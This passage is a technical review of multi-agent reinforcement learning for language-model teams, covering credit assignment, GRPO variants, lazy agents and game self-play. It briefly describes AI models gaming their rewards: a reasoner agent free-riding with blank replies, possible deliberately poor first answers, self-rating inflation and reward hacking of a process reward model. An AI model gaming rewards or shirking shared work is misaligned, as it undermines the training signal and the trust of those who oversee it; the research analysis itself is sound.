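3. The four candidates form a group, which the software labels with the problem, the agent and the turn. GRPO's formula computes their advantages from the group's own mean and standard deviation, and all four go into the training data.
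4. Only the candidate with the highest reward enters the conversation. The next agent reads it and writes four candidates of its own.
5. When every agent has acted, the next turn begins. The conversation ends when the team solves the problem or after four turns.

The reward in the second step mixes a team part with a part for the role:

reward = α · team reward + local reward,

with α = 1 in all the experiments. In programming, the team reward is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward gives 0.1 if the code compiles, 0.1 if it runs without crashing and up to 0.8 for the share of hidden tests passed. A working program that passes half the tests therefore earns 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The tester's local reward depends mainly on whether a known correct solution passes its tests. This discourages wrong tests, but on its own it would also reward trivial ones.

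Advantages measure the four candidates against each other, so any amount added equally to all four rewards cancels out. A team reward given equally to every candidate at the end would therefore give no information about which one was better. It can help only if the program computes it separately for each candidate.

Zhao and colleagues then update the weights with the usual clipped objective. If each role has its own model, that model is trained only on its role's groups. If the roles share one model, a single update uses the groups from all roles, but answers have already been compared within each group, so a program is still never compared with a test.

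Keeping only the best candidate at each turn limits how many messages must be sampled. Two agents, each writing four candidates per turn for four turns, produce 32 messages. This choice relies on an explicit assumption by Zhao and colleagues that a message with a higher immediate score is at least as good for the final result. Under that assumption, they prove that always taking the highest-scoring action is optimal. The assumption is plausible for a move towards the goal in a maze, but less so for a question that helps a partner two turns later. Selection also trains each agent on better conversations than it will meet in use, where its partner writes one message per turn instead of choosing the best of four.

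### What training achieved

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, with their long "thinking" mode switched off. The puzzles were 4×4 Sudoku, path planning on a 10×10 grid and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. There were also three programming and three mathematics benchmarks. In the puzzles, one agent writes and runs code and the other checks the output and chooses the moves. In mathematics, one agent reasons in text and the other writes a program to compute the answer. Here are some of the results for the larger model, in per cent:

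| Method | Sudoku | Sokoban | Path planning | LiveCodeBench (programs) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 48.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 22.8 | 18.3 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 54.0 | 14.0 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| Team, untrained | 72.0 | 16.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 36.6 |
| Team, plain GRPO | 99.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 33.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared model | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 50.0 |
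| Team, AT-GRPO, separate models | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 33.1 | 57.0 |

Zhao and colleagues summarise the planning results as a rise from 14.0–47.0% with a single trained agent to 96.0–99.5%. The first range covers Sokoban and path planning but omits Sudoku, where the single agent scored 54%. The second range includes Sudoku.

Much of that rise doesn't come from how AT-GRPO forms its groups. On path planning, the untrained team already scored 71%, and plain GRPO brought it to 96%, as high as AT-GRPO. Sudoku shows the same pattern. AT-GRPO did better than plain GRPO on Sokoban, where plain GRPO reached 30%. On the six programming and mathematics benchmarks, plain GRPO lowered the larger team's scores, while AT-GRPO raised them, though by half a point or less on two. AT-GRPO changes the sampling as well as the grouping, so these results don't show how much each change contributed.

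In Sokoban, training also changed how the agents worked together. Before training, the code-writing agent computed a correct path for the box, but the planner walked that path itself and hit a wall. After training, the planner first moved behind the box and then pushed it along the path. Model size seems to limit what the agents learn. With 1.7 billion parameters, AT-GRPO reached only 10.0–11.5% on Sokoban, although it reached 96–97% on path planning.

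The puzzle rewards contained strong hints, such as whether a move lay on a shortest path, but these hints explain little of the accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training and rewarded only success and correct formatting, accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on path planning, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku.

Whether sharing weights between roles helped depended on the task. In programming, separate small models scored 2.4 points higher on average than a shared one. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the shared small model scored 39.6% and the separate ones 35.2%, perhaps because the agent that writes code also benefits from practice at reasoning. But with the larger model, separate weights did better on both AIME sets, so the pattern for mathematics is unclear. The separate models did specialise. When Zhao and colleagues swapped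 the two small models trained for path planning, accuracy fell from 96% to 6%.

### Is the single agent a fair opponent?

The comparison gives the team an advantage in tools. In the puzzles, one team member can write and run a search algorithm, while the single agent must work out its moves unaided. In mathematics, only the team has a code interpreter. In programming, the team sees what happens when its program runs on its own tests. A comparison with MAPoRL on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, shows the size of this effect. An untrained team with a code-writing member scored 84.4%, above the 81.0% of MAPoRL's trained agents.

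Zhao and colleagues also trained the small model's two path-planning roles separately. These roles scored 11.0% and 14.5% alone, and 16.0% when they worked together. Training them as a team raised the score to 96%. The tools were the same in both cases, so they do not fully explain the improvement. The roles evidently learned to use each other's output only when they were trained together.

The team also used more computing on programming, where a training step took about 10 minutes, against 5 for the single agent, with the same number of steps for both. In games, generating the rollouts took the team less time, 1.5 minutes against 2.8, because a competent team finishes early. Zhao and colleagues tried giving the single agent extra turns to revise its work, but this lowered its performance. On LiveCodeBench, the trained larger model fell from 25.7% to 16.8%. However, an agent that rereads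 its own answer gains no new information. Better controls would be a single agent with the same interpreter and test results, and a vote over several independent answers, but the baselines include neither.

Feng and colleagues offer a fairer comparison in mathematics, where a solver and a verifier work without tools. Their Dr. MAS teams scored 3.1 to 5.7 points higher than a single agent trained with GRPO, averaged over six benchmarks. On search questions, the teams scored 0.4 to 4.4 points higher. These gains are probably a better guide to what a second agent adds than the jump from 14% to 98% on Sokoban.

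### One advantage for the whole team

Unlike AT-GRPO, multi-agent group relative policy optimization (MAGRPO) uses no role rewards. The agents write at the same time, each from its own prompt, and software combines their messages into one answer with one reward. The team produces several joint answers from the same point in the conversation. Each answer's advantage is its total reward minus the group's average, and every agent receives that same advantage. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which describes MAGRPO among its baselines, says that each role still has its own policy, updated independently.

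This method compares only joint answers, so it never compares a tester with a coder. Its weakness, as with any shared reward, is credit assignment. If one agent writes a good function and its partner writes a broken one, the update discourages both.

Several turns make this expensive. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, worked out the cost when every joint answer branches into K new ones at the next turn. With n agents and H turns, the number of messages is

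n · K · (K^H − 1) / (K − 1).

For two agents, four turns and K = 4, this comes to 680 messages, compared with AT-GRPO's 32. Reducing K to 2 lowers the total to 60. But if we make the idealised assumption that the branches are independent, the variance of the first turn's gradient shrinks as 1/K^H, so reducing K from 4 to 2 makes that variance 16 times larger.

A value network avoids the branching, because it predicts the baseline from a single conversation. In their actor-critic paper, Liu and colleagues treat a whole message as one action and compute the advantage at each turn as

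reward for the turn + γ · (predicted future reward after it) − (predicted future reward before it).

If the network predicts 0.4 before a turn and 0.6 after it, and the turn earns a reward of 0.1, the advantage with γ = 1 is 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.3. In CoLLM-DC, each agent has its own value network, which reads only that agent's history. CoLLM-CC instead uses one central network that reads every agent's history. Like MAGRPO, CoLLM-CC gives every agent the same advantage at a given turn, so it improves how credit is divided among turns but not among agents.

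Each team had two models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over five runs. For Minecraft, a block-building game, the scores measure how much the finished building overlaps with the specified one.

| Task | MAGRPO | Separate value networks | Central value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Expanding abstracts | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
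| Programming, two turns | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Minecraft lettering, four turns | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Minecraft house under attack, four turns | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

On the writing tasks, where rewards come quickly and every answer earns a partial score, all three methods did about equally well. These scores are a poor measure of writing quality, since the reward was based on relative length, overlap in vocabulary and the frequency of transition words. In programming, one wrong token can reduce the reward to zero. MAGRPO matched the central network there but needed about 5,000 time steps to settle, compared with 2,000 for the central network. The separate networks oscillated late in training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to these sudden drops in reward. In the four-turn Minecraft tasks, the separate networks never converged, because each received only its own agent's history while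 the partner's policy kept changing. The central network was clearly best on the lettering task. Its lead on the house task was small, and a single trained seven-billion-parameter model scored higher, at 55.9.

A central value network is not better in every setting. Before anyone trained language-model teams this way, *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) found that central and separate value networks each have advantages and drawbacks. Liu and colleagues did not test AT-GRPO, but the methods' requirements suggest where each fits. AT-GRPO needs a program that can score every message as soon as it appears, while MAGRPO needs only one score for the joint answer and suits short tasks. A value network suits tasks with rare or late rewards better, which is partly why *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a general training system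 for language-model teams, uses PPO-style updates.

### When a team needs fewer samples

None of these methods shows whether a task is worth dividing. Su and Wu derived bounds on the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best possible average reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a single agent with d trainable dimensions needs on the order of d/ε² samples. If the task splits into K independent subtasks, the number of trainable dimensions in the largest agent replaces d, so three agents with d/3 dimensions each need a third as many samples.

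If later subtasks depend on earlier ones, errors carry over from one subtask to the next, and the bound becomes K² times the sum of the agents' dimensions, divided by ε². The same three agents may then need nine times as many samples as the single agent. If each is as large as the single agent, which is common when every role starts from the same model, the factor is 27. These are upper bounds, so a larger factor weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that training is slower. Still, small experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the direction of the bounds. A team learned faster when the task consisted of several unrelated word problems, while a single agent learned faster when the task was split into thinking about one problem and solving it.

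AT-GRPO's coder and tester outperformed the single agent, even though they depend heavily on each other and are full-size models. This does not contradict the theory, which compares one agent with several on the same task with the same information and does not cover cases where only the team receives an interpreter or test results.

A designer can also force independence by rewarding each role for its own subtask, as AT-GRPO's local rewards partly do. If m is the largest gap between this artificial reward and the true one, the bound on required samples grows as 1/(ε − 2m)², and it gives no guarantee once 2m reaches ε. With ε = 0.1, a gap of 0.03 multiplies the required samples by about six.

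### When the rewards themselves are noisy

Comparing each role's answers only with its own does not help if the scores are wrong. Reward models occasionally give an absurdly high or low score, and one such score can shift the baseline for a whole batch. For example, if eight rewards alternate between 0.2 and 0.1 and a ninth is 10 by mistake, the mean is 1.24, and all eight correctly scored answers look worse than average.

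Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the mean with an estimate that resists such outliers. They start from the median of means, a known technique that divides the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Three blocks of three rewards give averages of 0.17, 0.13 and 3.43, so the median is 0.17. The technique fails when most of the blocks contain faulty scores. Li and colleagues therefore also replace each block's average with a centre that gives distant rewards less weight, and they use the data to fit how quickly the weight falls with distance. At one setting, a reward ten units of scale from the centre counts about a tenth as much as one close to it.

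Li and colleagues combined the estimator with a protocol in which two agents answer, criticise each other's answers and then rewrite their own. Each agent's reward is the score of its rewritten answer plus a multiple of its partner's improvement. The second term directly rewards useful criticism, but it also rewards improvements that the partner would have made anyway. If one model played both roles with shared weights, it could gain by writing poor first answers that leave room for improvement. They train two separate policies, so neither agent is rewarded for its own poor first answer. They report better results than GRPO-based training in mathematics and in a drone-navigation task.

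The estimator corrects the baseline but still divides by the ordinary standard deviation, which the faulty score in the example raises from 0.05 to 3.1. The genuine answers now fall on the correct sides of the baseline, but the difference in advantage between a reward of 0.2 and one of 0.1 shrinks from 2 to 0.03, and the answer with the faulty score still has by far the largest influence on the update.

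## When one partner stops contributing

If a team shares one reward and one agent can solve a problem alone, its partner gets the same reward for a blank message as for a useful one. Economists call this free-riding. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided mathematical problem solving between a planning agent and a reasoning agent. A later group found that the reasoning agent gradually stopped contributing during training.

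### A planner and a reasoner

In ReMA (Reinforced Meta-thinking Agents), a planner decides what to try and reviews progress, and a reasoner does the detailed work. In the simplest version, the planner writes one plan and the reasoner writes one solution. The agents have separate weights, and training alternates between them, freezing one while updating the other.

The reasoner receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer without it. A plan's reward is the average correctness of the solutions the reasoner samples from it. The planner is penalized by 1 if it writes an answer in the format reserved for the reasoner, because it is meant to guide the solution rather than supply it.

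Wan and colleagues compared this team with single agents, averaging accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks (in per cent):

| Model | One agent, untrained | One agent, trained | One agent that plans first, trained | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |

ReMA has the highest average each time, but some of the benchmarks are tiny. The Qwen team's whole gain over the untrained model comes from solving four more problems on each of two benchmarks, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). It scored slightly below the untrained model on four of the other five.

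### The multi-turn objective

In the longer version the two agents alternate for many turns. One set of weights plays both roles and learns from both at once. Each agent maximises

average over rollouts of (1/T) · sum over its T turns of min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

This modifies GRPO's clipped objective. The advantage A is still the same for every turn of a rollout, but ρ is now the average of the probability ratios of all the tokens in a turn. If a turn has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the average is 1.1, which lies inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, so the whole turn contributes to the update. With a positive advantage, clipping token by token would have dropped the first token from the update. Wan and colleagues wanted to treat a message as a single action and to stop long messages from dominating the update.

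The other change is the factor 1/T, which keeps rollouts with many turns from outweighing those with few.

Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and test accuracy rose by about 5% on average. But training was sensitive to the limits on message length and number of turns. With some limits, the model produced long repetitions or began returning empty messages after a few turns.

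### Measuring who contributes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined those empty messages in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520 itself. The reasoner sent an empty message. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoner copied 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2!·2!) = 1,260. A penalty for answers in the reserved format would not have caught this, because the planner wrote its result as ordinary working.

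Zhang and colleagues measured such behaviour across many conversations by adapting a technique based on attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens. They blocked all attention to one message in every layer and recomputed the model's predictions for the next message. They defined the message's influence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the block. An influence close to zero means that the next message would have been much the same without the earlier one.

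Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Zhang and colleagues call the reasoner a lazy agent. When they used a prompt that told the reasoner never to give a blank reply and the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner, the gap in influence narrowed but did not close.

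The measure records only the effect on the next message, so it misses what the reasoner's final answer contributes, because no message follows it. A reasoner that did all its work in its last turn would look lazy too.

Accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.0% for the untrained agents, 74.4% after ReMA training, 75.6% with the added prompt and 78.4% with the full set of remedies described below. The benchmark has 500 problems, so the drop after ReMA training is three problems and could easily be due to chance.

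It is also unclear which system produced the first two scores. Wan and colleagues had already published identical scores for the same model, 75.0% for a single untrained agent and 74.4% for ReMA with one plan and one solution. Four of the seven benchmark scores that Zhang and colleagues give for ReMA match that earlier version's scores to two decimal places. If the 74.4% comes from that version, it can't show the effect of long conversations on accuracy. The decline in the reasoner's influence is better evidence of laziness than the scores are.

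### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the factor 1/T. If one successful conversation has two turns per agent and another has five, dividing by T gives each turn a weight of 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second. If both began with the same messages, the update pushes two and a half times as hard towards the continuation that ended sooner.

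Their theorem states this generally. Let Z be a turn's contribution to the gradient before the division, with S for the short conversation and L for the long one. The short conversation has the larger effect whenever

(size of Z in L) / (size of Z in S) < T in L / T in S.

In the example, the long conversation's contribution would have to be at least 2.5 times as large as the short one's for the objective not to favour the short one. The proof takes one line of algebra, because the gradient for a turn is Z/T. To connect this with laziness, Zhang and colleagues counted turns during the first 20 training steps. Conversations with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter than the others, so an objective that favours short conversations would also favour lazy ones.

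The theorem compares only the sizes of updates, and it applies to failures too. A two-turn failure is discouraged two and a half times as strongly per turn as a five-turn failure. Zhang and colleagues say the shorter failure is penalised less, which contradicts their own formula.

This changes the conclusion, because GRPO measures each reward against the group's average. Suppose half of all conversations about a question succeed. After a good start, 90% succeed, whether they end after two turns or five. Ignoring the standard deviation, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. Dividing by the number of turns gives +0.20 per turn for the short continuation and +0.08 for the long one, so the update favours finishing. After a poor start, only 10% succeed and the average advantage is −0.4, which gives −0.20 and −0.08 per turn, so the update favours carrying on. If good and poor starts are equally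 common and the model can't tell them apart, the two effects cancel.

The division encourages the model to shorten conversations that are going well and prolong those that are going badly. Dr. GRPO removes a token-level bias with the same pattern.

Even a real preference for fewer turns would not be the same as laziness, because two agents can share the work in a two-turn exchange, and one agent can send blank messages throughout a ten-turn exchange. The factor 1/T is also the same for both agents, so it does not explain why the reasoner, rather than the planner, stops contributing.

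An experiment by Wan and colleagues points to a more general cause. They let the planner choose between breaking a problem into parts, rewriting it and leaving the plan empty. Each conversation had one plan and one solution, so T was always 1 and dividing by it had no effect. A planner with one billion parameters still converged quickly on the empty plan, which avoided penalties for badly formatted output. A planner with eight billion parameters learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem.

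If a partner succeeds or fails regardless of what an agent writes, the average gradient from the reward doesn't push the agent's messages in any particular direction. A minor pressure can then decide what the agent learns. For the small planner it was a formatting penalty, and in long conversations it may be the division by turns. ReMA's planner also writes first and has the same weights as the reasoner, so it can do the reasoner's job itself.

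### Three remedies and their ablations

Zhang and colleagues' method, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by T and adds two terms to each turn's advantage:

advantage = outcome + 0.1 · influence + 0.1 · restart.

All three quantities are standardised first, so a message whose influence is two standard deviations above average gains 0.2.

The influence term compares the probability of the next message with and without the current one in the context. A single comparison depends heavily on wording and on how one conversation continued, so the method groups messages whose numerical representations are nearly identical (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9) and gives each the group's average score. If three versions of "count the repeated letters" score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, each receives 0.6. Averaging requires no extra conversations. The printed formula subtracts the log-probability with the message from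 the log-probability without it, so a message that makes the next one more likely gets a negative score. This is presumably a misprint, because the method makes sense only with the order reversed.

The restart term addresses a risk that grows as the agents talk more, which is that the reasoner keeps building on its own early mistakes. The reasoner can write a special marker, discard its earlier messages and start again from the planner's instructions. To score a restart, the software hides the reasoner's earlier messages and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less probable:

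| Final answer | More probable without the old messages | Less probable without them |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | +1 |

A restart is worthwhile if removing the old messages makes a right answer more probable, because this means the messages were hindering the reasoner. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a geometry problem, but the reasoner had already found all four corners of the figure correctly before the restart and listed the same four afterward. The example therefore shows only that the restart did no harm.

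They trained versions of the seven-billion-parameter model with one remedy missing (accuracy in per cent):

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Division by turns kept | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence term | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restart term | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

The differences on AIME amount to one or two problems. On OlympiadBench, which is much larger, the influence term matters most, followed by dropping the division. All these figures measure accuracy, not how the agents share the work. The reasoner's influence rose steadily under Dr. MAMR, but the method rewards influence directly, so the rise is weak evidence of better collaboration.

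Averaged over seven benchmarks, Dr. MAMR scored 58.4% with the seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 55.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO and 52.0% for ReMA. With 14 billion parameters, the scores were 62.5%, 58.1% and 57.2%, in the same order. Dr. MAMR also avoided ReMA's collapse, in which reward dropped to zero after 150 steps. Part of Dr. MAMR's lead may have other causes. Before reinforcement learning, its model learned to imitate examples of restarts written by GPT-4o. Also, if the matching ReMA scores do come from the earlier paper, ReMA trained on a different set of problems.

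Zhang and colleagues also tried a process reward model, which judges whether each step of reasoning is correct. Training collapsed within about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. Another possible cause appears in their printed formula, which adds the score to the probability ratio ρ instead of to the advantage. A turn with a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.9 is then treated as having a ratio of 1.9, so clipping removes it from the update if its advantage is positive but not if it is negative. If the code follows the formula, the model learned almost entirely from turns with negative advantages.

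### Counterfactual credit

Influence measures whether a message changed the conversation. Counterfactual credit measures whether an agent changed the result. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use it to train a Thinker, which writes some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the same problem without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is

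Δ = reward of the team − reward of the Solver alone.

Here are four attempts at one problem, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Attempt | Team | Solver alone | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A shared reward would encourage the Thinker's messages in attempts 1 and 2 equally. CCPO encourages only the message in attempt 2, where the Solver failed without the Thinker's help, and discourages the one in attempt 3, where the Thinker seems to have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

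These credits depend on an arbitrary pairing, because the Solver's solo answers are independent samples and nothing connects the third one with the Thinker's third message. If the same four solo results had come in the order 1, 1, 0, 0, every credit would be zero. In the order 0, 0, 1, 1, the credits would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. Averaged over all possible orders, they are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which ranks the messages exactly as a shared reward does.

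Li and colleagues prove a closely related result, that the solo reward is only a baseline because it doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so it cannot change what the Thinker is trained to do on average. They argue that it reduces noise compared with having no baseline, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average. The Solver's solo success rate is the same for all four attempts, so this subtraction cancels it and leaves mostly noise from the arbitrary pairing of solo answers with messages. They also squash the credits with an S-shaped function before normalising them, which complicates the arithmetic but doesn't link a solo answer to a particular message.

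The solo success rate shows whether a problem needs a Thinker, but not which of the Thinker's messages was best. Sampling several Solver replies to each message would show which was best, and ReMA's simplest version scores its plans this way.

CCPO can't remove the Solver without losing the answer, so it rewards the Solver with a weighted mix of the team's result and the Solver's solo result. The weights are equal when the Thinker has contributed nothing on average, and shift towards the team's result as the Thinker becomes more useful.

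The four models trained with GRPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on MATH-500 with CCPO than with a shared reward. Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. On AMC 2023, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 57.5% with a shared reward to 45.0% with CCPO, while Llama-3.1-8B rose from 25.0% to 35.0%. Each figure comes from a single run. When a different seven-billion-parameter model was trained with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, it scored 84.4% on MATH-500 with CCPO and 87.0% with a shared reward. CCPO also samples 12 messages for four attempts instead of 8, and Li and colleagues did not give the shared-reward runs extra computing to match.

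After CCPO training, the Solvers used what the Thinkers wrote. Removing the Thinker at test time lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 4.6 points for the smallest model and by about 1.5 points for two larger ones. Li and colleagues report this test only for CCPO, so a shared reward might have produced the same dependence.

The same paper describes SEPO, a method that needs less computation, in which each agent rates its own contribution and its partner's. The ratings change an agent's reward by at most 0.2. A highly rated agent gets more credit for a right answer and more blame for a wrong one, so an agent benefits from inflating its own rating only when the team is likely to be right. In the GSPO comparison above, SEPO scored 87.0%, the same as the shared reward.

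### An influential mistake

The planner's miscount in the ELLIPSE problem was very influential because everything that followed depended on it, so a method that rewards influence should be tested on messages like this one. Suppose the message's outcome advantage is −1 and its influence is two standard deviations above average. Dr. MAMR gives it −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so the update still discourages the mistake, but less than it would discourage a harmless remark in the same conversation. If every conversation about the problem fails, the outcome advantage is zero, and the update encourages the mistake because only the 0.2 is left.

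Counterfactual credit handles this case better in principle. The planner's credit is −1 if the reasoner would have found 1,260 alone, and 0 if it would have failed anyway. Zhang's survey of credit assignment warns against merging such quantities into a single notion of credit, because a message can predict or shape what comes next without improving the result.

The counterfactual is harder to obtain when agents use tools during a conversation. Zhang points out that feeding a transcript back into a model does not restore the files, web pages or other surroundings as they were at that moment. Two situations with identical transcripts can therefore differ, and it may be impossible to tell from the text even whether an agent helped or hurt.

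### Two agents who can each be spared

Assigning credit by removing one agent at a time gives odd results when agents can replace each other. Suppose A and B can each solve a problem reliably, and the team succeeds if either does. The team still succeeds when either one is removed, so both receive zero credit for a success that needed one of them. If the problem needs both agents, removing either causes failure, so each receives the full credit of 1 and the credits add up to twice the reward.

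The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the reward exactly among the agents. It gives each agent the average amount it adds to the reward when it joins the team, taken over every possible order of joining. If either of two agents can earn a reward of 1 alone, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each gets 0.5. If both are needed, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each still gets 0.5. Zhang and colleagues call their influence measure "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar messages rather than combinations of agents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing one agent isn't a full Shapley calculation and can mislead when agents' contributions interact strongly.

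An exact division of the reward isn't necessarily the best training signal. Let A succeed with probability a and B, independently, with probability b. Then

B's credit when B alone is removed = b(1 − a),

B's Shapley value = b(1 − a/2).

If A never fails, credit based on B's marginal contribution is zero whatever B does. This is accurate, since no improvement in B could raise the team's score, but it provides no signal to keep B from deteriorating. B's credit recovers only when A begins to fail, and at a = 0.9 it is still just 0.1b. The Shapley value gives B a credit of b/2 even when A never fails, so B continues to be trained as a backup. That is useful if A might later be replaced or meet harder problems, and wasted effort otherwise.

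The amount of computation required limits the choice of credit-assignment method. An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for every combination of agents, or 8 results for three agents and 1,024 for ten. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding under shared rewards among its open problems. It names one method with Shapley-based credit, SHARP, and leaves open whether approximations remain practical with about 100 agents or more.

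In *Route, Communicate, and Reason*, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2026) train four small networks that choose which language models to consult and how those models share information. They decided against counterfactual credit because testing every combination of the four would take 16 passes. Instead, they give all participants the same team advantage, which they describe as "noisy but unbiased". To discourage free-riding, they add a reward for the probability that each consulted agent assigns to the right answer, averaged over the agents. This rewards an agent's improvement even when a partner would have answered correctly anyway, but with four agents, that improvement counts for only a quarter as much as it would in an individual reward. The language models stay frozen, so the experiment does not test whether this reward would keep a model contributing during training.

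## One model playing both sides of a game

When agents share a reward, one can stop contributing and still collect it, whereas in a zero-sum game the opponent gains if an agent slacks off. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to play simple games against themselves, then tested them on mathematics and science questions that were not used in training. Average scores rose by up to 10.5 points. The method needs neither a judge nor problems with known answers, because the rules of the game determine who wins.

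### The games and the gradient

SPIRAL uses three text games. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board. Kuhn Poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player holds one card, the third stays out of play, and the players check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade goods such as wood and gold that they value differently, and the player whose holdings gain more value wins.

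One set of weights plays both sides. The state s is everything the current player may see. In games with hidden information, this includes earlier moves. The action y is a whole message containing reasoning followed by a move. Software passes only the move to the opponent. All rewards are zero until the game ends, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

The gradient adds up both players' turns:

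∇J = average over games of [ sum over player 1's turns of A₁·∇log π(y | s, player 1) + sum over player 2's turns of A₂·∇log π(y | s, player 2) ].

This is REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient without PPO's clipping. However, the published settings list a clipping range of 0.2 and two passes over each batch, so some clipping probably happened on the second pass. Training included no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

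Each advantage A is the player's reward R minus a running baseline b, and the software keeps a separate baseline for each game and each player:

b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·R, A = R − b.

Liu and colleagues call this role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE). A single baseline for both players would help even less here than the pooled baseline did for the coder and the tester. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameSmith* that the two players' rewards in a zero-sum game always average zero, so a shared baseline would subtract almost nothing.

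### One finished game

Suppose the first player has been winning 60% of tic-tac-toe games and losing the rest. The baselines are then about +0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second. In the next game, the first player wins on the seventh move, so it has written four messages and the second player has written three.

SPIRAL's algorithm updates the baseline before computing the advantage. The first player's baseline becomes 0.95·0.2 + 0.05·1 = 0.24, which gives an advantage of 1 − 0.24 = +0.76. The second player's baseline becomes −0.24 and its advantage −0.76. Every token in the winner's four messages gets +0.76, and every token in the loser's three gets −0.76, even if two of those moves were sound and only one was a blunder. The other results would have given:

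| Result | First player's advantage | Second player's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +0.76 | −0.76 |
| Draw | −0.19 | +0.19 |
| Second player wins | −1.14 | +1.14 |

An upset moves the weights more than an expected win, and a draw counts slightly against the player who had the first move.

Updating the baseline before subtracting it does no harm here, even though a baseline normally must not depend on the response it is subtracted from. The result is R − (0.95·b + 0.05·R) = 0.95·(R − b), which is the ordinary advantage made 5% smaller.

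### What 400 steps of play achieved

Training ran for 400 steps with 128 samples per step and took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips for the four-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over six mathematics benchmarks and two tests of science and general knowledge. The middle column gives results for models trained to imitate 25,000 winning game records from a larger model.

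| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions or answer questions. They gained 8.0 to 10.5 points, while the two models that developers had already tuned gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Three runs of Qwen3-4B-Base with different random seeds also averaged 44.5%, so the large gains are not a fluke of one run.

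This pattern suggests that self-play mostly brings out reasoning that a base model is already capable of but does not reliably use. Another experiment supports this interpretation. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 34.0% to 46.0%, and self-play afterwards added only 1.9 points. If self-play taught a separate skill, we would expect it to add more.

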